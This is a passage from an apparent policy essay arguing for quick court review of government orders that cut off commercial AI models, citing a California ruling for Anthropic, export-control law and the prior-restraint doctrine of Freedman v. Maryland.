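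The remaining safeguard is quick court review, which is possible when the law allows a proper challenge. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, about as long as the June controls lasted. ECRA mostly does not allow such a challenge. Congress could restore ordinary court review for orders that cut off a commercial AI model and set a deadline for the first ruling. Judges can read classified evidence in private, as they do when a group challenges its designation as a foreign terrorist organisation.

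The Constitution may already require some of this. Mark and Scher argue that restricting online access to a model would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor could hold back a film only briefly before going to court, and had to prove there that the ban was justified. Judges have not settled whether access to a model deserves the same protection, and they would probably defer more to the government when it fears a cyberattack.

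Even a cautious judge could usefully review an order without deciding how dangerous the model is. In June, for example, a court could have asked Commerce why a narrower order would not have been enough.
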